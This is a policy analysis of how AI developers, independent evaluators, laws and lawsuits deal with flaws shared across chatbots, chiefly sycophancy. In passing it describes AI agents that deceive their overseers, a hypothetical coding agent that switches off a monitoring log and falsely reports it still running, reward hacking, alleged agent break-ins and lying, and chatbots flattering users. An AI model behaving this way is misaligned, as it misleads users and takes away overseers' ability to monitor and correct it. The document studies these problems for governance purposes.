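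For sycophancy, a researcher can reasonably start by sending the report to the companies herself, because they don't have to release their fixes together. She can also send it to a coordinator, who could find developers she had missed, hold the private test questions and record each company's reply.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Companies could also tell each other about flaws directly. Several large developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the risks of their most advanced models. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported in March 2025 that every member had signed a voluntary agreement to share some kinds of information. The group had already helped Anthropic notify researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

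According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the members in May 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information in three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. The examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (inputs that someone has designed to make a model fail), data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) and other attempts to get around safeguards.
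- **Threats**, such as people or groups trying to break into a model or manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern** that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

A company that receives information may use it for nine purposes, all limited to safety and security, such as designing tests, improving its defenses, or creating training data that corrects a known safety gap. Under these terms, a company that received a competitor's report on sycophancy could run the competitor's test on its own chatbot and train against the flaw. It is less clear whether a member may share such a report in the first place.

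A cautious company lawyer would probably conclude that ordinary sycophancy falls outside the first category. Every example in that category involves someone attacking a model, and the Frontier Model Forum describes the scope as deliberately narrow, focused on the most serious risks specific to advanced AI. Taken literally, though, the category could include sycophancy, since a chatbot that endorses false beliefs isn't doing what its developer intended.

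Strategic deception is more likely to qualify, at least when an agent deceives the people overseeing it, because that bears on whether a model might act autonomously in dangerous ways, which the third category mentions. A sales agent that lies about a used car probably doesn't qualify. The same distinction applies to reward hacking. Disabling a monitoring system to finish a task looks like a serious autonomy problem, but looking up the answer to a coding exercise does not.

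The forum keeps the scope narrow because, it argues, specific categories bring together the people who work on each problem and spare them reports they can't use. That seems right for jailbreaks and bioweapons, where the same few specialists need to react quickly. However, the forum also writes that voluntary sharing suits less serious problems and early warning signs, which don't merit a formal incident report to a government. A rise in sycophancy across several developers' models would be a good example of such a sign. A separate channel for behavioral flaws would therefore fit the forum's reasoning without burdening the security specialists.

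Competition law is another reason for caution. Rivals that meet regularly to exchange information could also coordinate prices or products, so the forum designed its legal and technical arrangements to comply with antitrust rules and protect members' intellectual property. Sharing a jailbreak reveals little about a company's business plans, but a frank discussion of sycophancy could reveal how the company trains its raters or when its next model is due. People also tend to prefer chatbots that take their side, so a joint promise to reduce flattery would be an agreement between competitors about a feature that attracts customers. Members could lower this risk by sharing tests and results but leaving each company to decide what to change and when.

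The forum has published little about how well the agreement works. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* stated that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to improve their models. It did not say how many reports members had shared or give an example of a behavioral flaw. The agreement does show that six competitors can share sensitive findings under rules their lawyers accept, which matters for any wider scheme.

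### Companies outside the forum

xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral are not among the six members, although researchers have found behavioral flaws in models from all four. xAI's Grok 4.7 had the highest score in *CheatBench*, for example, and Mistral's and Alibaba's models were far more sycophantic than OpenAI's in the 2026 comparison of 17 models. If the forum's members did share a good test for sycophancy among themselves, some of the developers that most needed it wouldn't receive it.

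The forum said in February 2026 that it planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other developers of advanced models. It was still working on this in May. Open-weight developers are particularly important to add, because a flaw in their models can pass to every model derived from them.

Companies outside the forum sometimes join other voluntary arrangements. xAI signed the White House's September 2026 accord on AI safety alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Mistral signed a French declaration on AI safety, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). So xAI and Mistral may also be open to joining a system for sharing findings about behavior.

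Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may instead create a new safety standards organization. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for reporting safety incidents and for certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers remain unclear, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. If the organization defined an incident as a single harmful event, it would miss sycophancy, much as existing forms do. It could avoid this by also asking for reports when the rate of a known flaw rises above an agreed level.

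### Evaluators who work inside several companies

An outside evaluator may notice that two companies' models share a flaw before either company does. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as OpenAI's assessors. METR therefore has agreements with two leading competitors, and it says it has also worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

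Some of this work concerns behavioral flaws directly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to find out how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine human control and whether OpenAI's tests can bring out such behavior. Both teams could learn about causes of these flaws that outsiders who can only question a chatbot would not see.

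The terms of these agreements determine what an evaluator may tell others. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes Anthropic, describes the company's agreement with METR. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools at Anthropic. METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what it removed.

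Under these terms, METR could probably publish the finding that a Claude model flatters its users. It might not be able to publish the cause if the explanation involved confidential details of the model or its training. Other developers would then learn that they should test for the flaw but not how to repair it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from early November, shows how much a company may want to withhold. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, which is broader than the categories it had announced in October. A report on sycophancy might lose less, because the subject is less commercially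 sensitive than how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. But a training method that reduces sycophancy without making a chatbot worse would also help competitors, so Anthropic could object to publishing it too.

OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research also has the right to disclose the limits it worked under. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the program seemed much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reached the same conclusion but praised the choice of assessors. Having less access makes it harder for evaluators to trace a flaw to its cause.

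A delay does little harm if the flaw is in a model that nobody outside the company uses yet, because the company can repair the model before any user receives bad advice from it. If the released version has the same flaw, the evaluator has the same reason to publish promptly as any other researcher. An agreement on delays could treat these two situations differently.

METR's rules may also stop it from noticing a shared flaw. METR (2026) explains that only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers. They refer to the model by a code name, such as "playful-panda", and avoid naming its developer even with colleagues who know. If METR applies these rules to its new teams, one researcher could find a flaw at Anthropic while a colleague finds the same flaw at OpenAI, and neither would learn of the other's result. The rules protect the trust METR needs to get access to the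 companies, so dropping them would be a mistake. If both companies agreed, METR could ask one senior person to compare the findings.

Publishing the result without naming the companies would protect their identities only if enough companies fit the description. If METR wrote that two of the five developers it has worked with had a flaw, there would be ten possible pairs. If it wrote that the flaw appeared at both companies where it has embedded teams, readers could identify both.

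METR has already published results from several companies together, in a report on the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside AI companies. It tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then chose which confidential evidence METR could use in public. The same method would work for deception or reward hacking, but a company can withhold embarrassing evidence, so a flaw may be more widespread than it appears in the public report.

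Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by testing models that are already public. METR lets its staff compare named companies' models when public information supports the comparison. If its researchers suspected a shared flaw, they could write a new test, run it on the released versions of Claude and ChatGPT, and send the results to both companies and to developers that METR has never worked with. They would have to make sure the choice of test didn't reveal anything confidential. Other researchers could check the results because anyone can use these products, and neither company would need to approve the evidence.

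## Laws and lawsuits on who must report and who is responsible

No major AI law in force in December 2026 clearly requires anyone to report the eight chatbots' sycophancy. Developers of the most capable models must report some problems to governments, but usually only after someone has been harmed. They don't have to tell competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports | To whom | Must anyone tell other companies? |
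|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident, such as a death | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| California's SB 53 | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | Frontier developers, and members of the public if they wish | The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | No |
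| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Large frontier developers | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers exploiting a vulnerability, or a severe security incident | Manufacturers of products that contain software | A national security response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Only a component's maker, from December 2027 |

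### Incidents and tendencies

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine model providers a year later.

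The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, adds deadlines of ten days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health. Separately, when signatories assess a model's systemic risks, they consider whether it tends to deceive people, make things up or resist changes to its goals, and they describe the assessment in a report to the AI Office. The report might well include a tendency to lie to overseers, but probably not ordinary flattery, unless the company connected it with large-scale manipulation.

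California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Three of the four kinds of incident listed by Mayer Brown (2025) require actual harm: tampering with or theft of a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

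The fourth kind is closer to a behavioral flaw, because nobody needs to have been hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Deception during tests designed to bring it out doesn't count, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

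Suppose a coding agent at an AI company switches off a monitoring log during ordinary work and tells the engineers that the log is still running. The company would have to report the incident if it showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. The provision does not cover the agent that lies about a used car, because that agent deceives a customer rather than its developer. The provision also does not cover a model that deceives its developer in 13 percent of tests built to tempt it, even though that rate is better evidence of a tendency than a single incident.

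A developer has 15 days to report to Cal OES, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The researcher with the eight chatbots could use the public reporting channel, but her finding wouldn't meet the definition. Even if it did, competitors would learn little, because the annual report Cal OES must write contains only anonymized, combined information.

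Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the basis of amendments that brought it closer to California's law, as MultiState (2025) had suggested they might. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident.

Rules based on incidents can treat companies with identical flaws very differently. Suppose each of the eight chatbots gives 225,000 bad health answers in 90 days, and one in a million of those answers leads to serious harm. Each company would have about a 20 percent chance of at least one serious incident. On average, one or two of the eight would have an incident to report under a rule like the EU's, and the others would have the same flaw but nothing to report. Even the companies with an incident might not find out about it, because a user who falls ill may never mention the chatbot.

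The Frontier Model Forum defends limiting mandatory reports to serious events, because too many minor reports could hide the ones that matter. It also warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a duty to report. Both points are reasonable, but this limit leaves sycophancy to voluntary systems, and few of them accept reports of it. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July 2026, would create another voluntary system, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That system would help with shared flaws only if it accepted measurements of how often a flaw occurs as well as reports of single events.

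### Telling the maker of a flawed component

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring companies to notify each other. From December 11, 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product must tell whoever makes or maintains the component, even if that is a group of volunteers. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share that too. If the rule had existed in 2021, a company that found the Log4j flaw in its own product would have had to tell the Apache Software Foundation.

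The rule doesn't cover sycophancy, because the Act defines a vulnerability as something a cyber threat can exploit. A similar rule for derivative models would first require each company to record which model and version it started from. It would also need a reporting trigger based on how often each model shows the flaw. If a derivative endorses false beliefs 25 percent of the time and its parent does so 24 percent of the time, the parent's developer should know. If the parent's rate is 5 percent, the company's own training probably caused the problem, and a report to the parent's developer would be much less useful.

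There may be no code to send as a fix, so the company would share its test and any training data or method that lowered the rate of the behavior. The parent model's developer would then need a duty to warn others who built on the model, at least with a notice on its download page.

Distillation is a harder case. The Allen Institute's OLMo picked up sycophancy partly from answers that Alibaba's models had written, but no Alibaba model is inside OLMo. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a teacher model counts as a component. If it did, a company that had secretly trained on a competitor's outputs would have to admit this to comply, and many probably wouldn't. A duty of this kind also does nothing for horizontal spread, because the six companies that trained their own models have no common supplier to notify.

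### Who answers for a modified open-weight model

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider under the AI Act. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of a third of the computation used to train the original model. A modifier who uses more than that counts as a provider, but their duties cover only the modification.

Suppose the ninth organization's model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token:

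6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of this is 2.1 × 10²⁴, so a modifier would have to train the model on about five trillion more tokens to become a provider. If one of the two companies with derivatives fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens, it used 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. (A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed number in its place. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³, which the company would reach at roughly 80 billion tokens.)

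The ninth organization remains the provider of the original, but its model is below the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It therefore has no duty to report serious incidents unless the Commission designates the model for another reason. If it releases the model under a free and open-source license, it also doesn't have to document the model's capabilities and limitations for companies that build on it. The two companies' modifications are below the modification threshold. Under the rules for general-purpose models, nobody would therefore have to report a serious incident with either derivative, even if a user died.

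A threshold based on computation is easy to apply and spares thousands of small companies from duties written for large developers, but it predicts a model's behavior poorly. Preference training was the stage that made OLMo much more sycophantic, even though it takes far less computation than pretraining.

Liability for harm follows different rules. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control is liable as its manufacturer. Courts will have to decide how much fine-tuning counts as substantial modification. An injured person can also claim against the maker of a defective component. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The Directive could make a company pay for one user's injury, but it doesn't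 require anyone to warn other users.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

American states have mostly approached chatbot behavior through consumer protection law. In January 2026, a month after the attorneys general sent their letter to 13 companies, Kentucky sued Character Technologies. This was the first state case over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. On June 12, New York served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, as Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

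On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The claim closest to sycophancy is that the chatbot pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people.

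The states also claim that OpenAI could have foreseen the harm and that it misled the public about how well it tested ChatGPT. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds allegations that agents broke into other companies' systems and lied to users. All of the incidents may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that has stronger protections. The states answer that the current version isn't clearly safer. Running the same test on the old and new versions would help settle this.

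Because the states have to show foreseeable harm and misleading statements, a notice from a researcher could become evidence. A company that is told its model has a sycophancy rate of 25 percent and continues to advertise careful testing is in a worse position than one that never measured the rate. Executives might also be personally at risk, because Florida's law can apply to officers who direct or knowingly permit deceptive practices, as theinnovationattorney explains in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*.

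OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. A spokesperson also said it was working with states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company." This is partly right as a point about policy, because an order against OpenAI would not change other chatbots, and people who like being flattered could switch to one of those. Meta took a similar position in August 2026, after agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The measures bound only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

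Idaho's complaint refers to ChatGPT's "uniquely dangerous features." Agreeableness is not unique to ChatGPT, since Cheng and colleagues found that all 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions more often than humans did. That finding might help OpenAI contest the word "uniquely," but it wouldn't show that ChatGPT was safe or that OpenAI had described its testing honestly.

### When every company does the same

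A company accused of carelessness often argues that it followed normal industry practice. The best-known American ruling on this argument is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather forecast, and few tug owners supplied one. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because radios were cheap and useful and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting them. Courts still generally treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but they don't let an industry set its own standard.

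Medicine is the main exception. Courts have traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors do, partly because judges and juries feel unqualified to second-guess them. AI developers could ask for the same treatment, since few jurors understand preference training. But a court would probably refuse, because developers have no licensing system or settled professional standards.

Custom is an even weaker defense to a claim of deception. In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), a company sold largely cotton underwear labeled as wool. The practice was so common that dealers no longer believed the labels. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because the labels still misled ordinary buyers. A chatbot company could similarly argue that everyone knows chatbots flatter people, but a user in distress might not know this.

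The Supreme Court has also considered the complaint that the government singled out one company. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), it allowed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to enforce an order against one firm without waiting for orders against its competitors, though the Commission could choose to wait if acting against one firm seemed unfair. The decision doesn't bind state attorneys general, but they have similar freedom to choose whom to sue. According to the October suits, ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market.

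Comparisons between developers can hurt a company that defends itself by citing industry custom. If all eight chatbots had a sycophancy rate of 25 percent, the company could claim that nobody knows how to do better. In real tests the rates vary widely, so a plaintiff could cite a competitor's less sycophantic model as evidence that a better design was possible. The company could reply that the ranking changes with the test, which is often true, or that the competitor's model is worse in some other way. Publishing a cheap repair that works on several models would weaken the defense for every company that ignored it.

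### What rivals may tell each other

Antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts automatically condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, and judge most others by their effects on competition. The American guidelines on collaboration between competitors dated from 2000, and federal agencies were still updating them in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

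AI companies can fairly safely share a test for sycophancy and the scores of models already on sale, especially if they later publish both. Agreeing to keep a finding private for two weeks is a small restriction. Agreeing on when each company will release its next model is much riskier, because customers benefit when one company improves its product before the others.

A good purpose doesn't necessarily make the riskier kind of agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh safety against competition. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing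 the agreement. The eight companies would be doing something similar if they agreed that a sycophancy rate of 10 percent was good enough and that none would aim lower.

Fixes for sycophancy don't have to come out together, so companies don't need to agree on release dates. The researcher or a coordinator can set the date for publishing the finding, but using a coordinator wouldn't protect companies that exchanged promises through it.

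AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for something much broader, an exemption that would let them slow development together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, a Trump administration official called this "moat-digging," meaning it would protect the companies from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also opposes an exemption. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) prefer guidance from the agencies, such as Justice Department letters reviewing a specific plan. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

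Legal protection limited to security threats would probably not cover behavioral flaws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, though ArcaMax reported that Congress was still struggling in June 2026 to renew it for the long term. In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) for AI companies. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) describes its protection as limited to threat information and defensive measures against defined national security risks. Flattery is unlikely to qualify as such a risk. A company that relied on the bill's protection in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for security, according to PolicyRisk's summary.

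The lack of an antitrust exemption matters less for sharing test results than the debate might suggest. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves AI companies more room for joint safety work than many assume. Legal uncertainty could still keep a cautious company silent, but a short statement from the agencies that sharing tests and rates for released models is acceptable would probably be enough to resolve it.

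### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement, on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. The signatories agreed to set up four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and an internal team should check that these controls work. An external auditor should assess the controls independently. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from all of them and make sure problems get fixed.

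The companies added dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3. By December 31, each is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish its work, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring one just by signing a contract.

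None of the four layers includes telling another developer about a flaw. The auditor reports to the company's board. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to compare sycophancy tests, but nothing obliges them to. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Two companies could also hire the same auditor, which might then notice a flaw they share, but its contracts would determine whether it could tell either of them.

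The White House's AI task force may take up the question of responsibility. In October it commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on three topics, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force's charter gives it 120 days, which would end around mid-February 2027.

### Four ways to assign responsibility

The strongest reason to make the original developer responsible is that it can repair the flaw once for everyone who builds on its model. It also knows the training data and usually has the most money and expertise. But it can't recall downloaded copies or control how others modify them. If the developer had to pay for harm from every derivative, it might stop releasing its models' parameters, and users would lose access to models that outsiders can inspect and repair.

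A company that offers a chatbot to the public has the closest contact with users, so it can warn them, change the chatbot's standing instructions the same day and check its records for people who received bad advice. Some of its choices, such as adding a profile of the user, can also make the flaw worse. But it may be unable to retrain the model, particularly if it rents access from a larger company. If it were solely responsible, the developer could also sell the same flawed model to many other businesses.

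Responsibility could instead fall on whoever last modified the model. Modifiers choose what to change and can test the result before releasing it, and without some responsibility they would have little reason to test. But they may have inherited the flaw and be unable to find its cause. The Allen Institute couldn't have discovered why OLMo was sycophantic by reading its training examples, and a small company with one engineer would have even less chance. It would be fairer to require modifiers only to measure how often the flaw appears before and after their changes, publish both figures and answer for any increase.

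The case for making the industry jointly responsible is strongest for horizontal spread, where every developer made a similar mistake and no single repair helps everyone. Courts have occasionally allowed similar claims. In *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), children had been injured by blasting caps, small explosives that carried no warning, and often nobody could tell which company had made the cap. A federal court in New York let their families try to hold six manufacturers and their trade association jointly liable because they had allegedly cooperated on safety and labeling.

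Chatbot users normally know which chatbot they used, so they rarely need a rule that spreads liability across companies. Joint liability would make careful developers pay for harm caused by careless ones, which would give the careful developers less reason to be careful. A joint duty to fund common tests and a coordinator avoids that problem because each company remains liable for its own model. But each company might assume that another will warn the public, so the law would have to name who must do it. It would also have to cover developers that have never joined a voluntary agreement.
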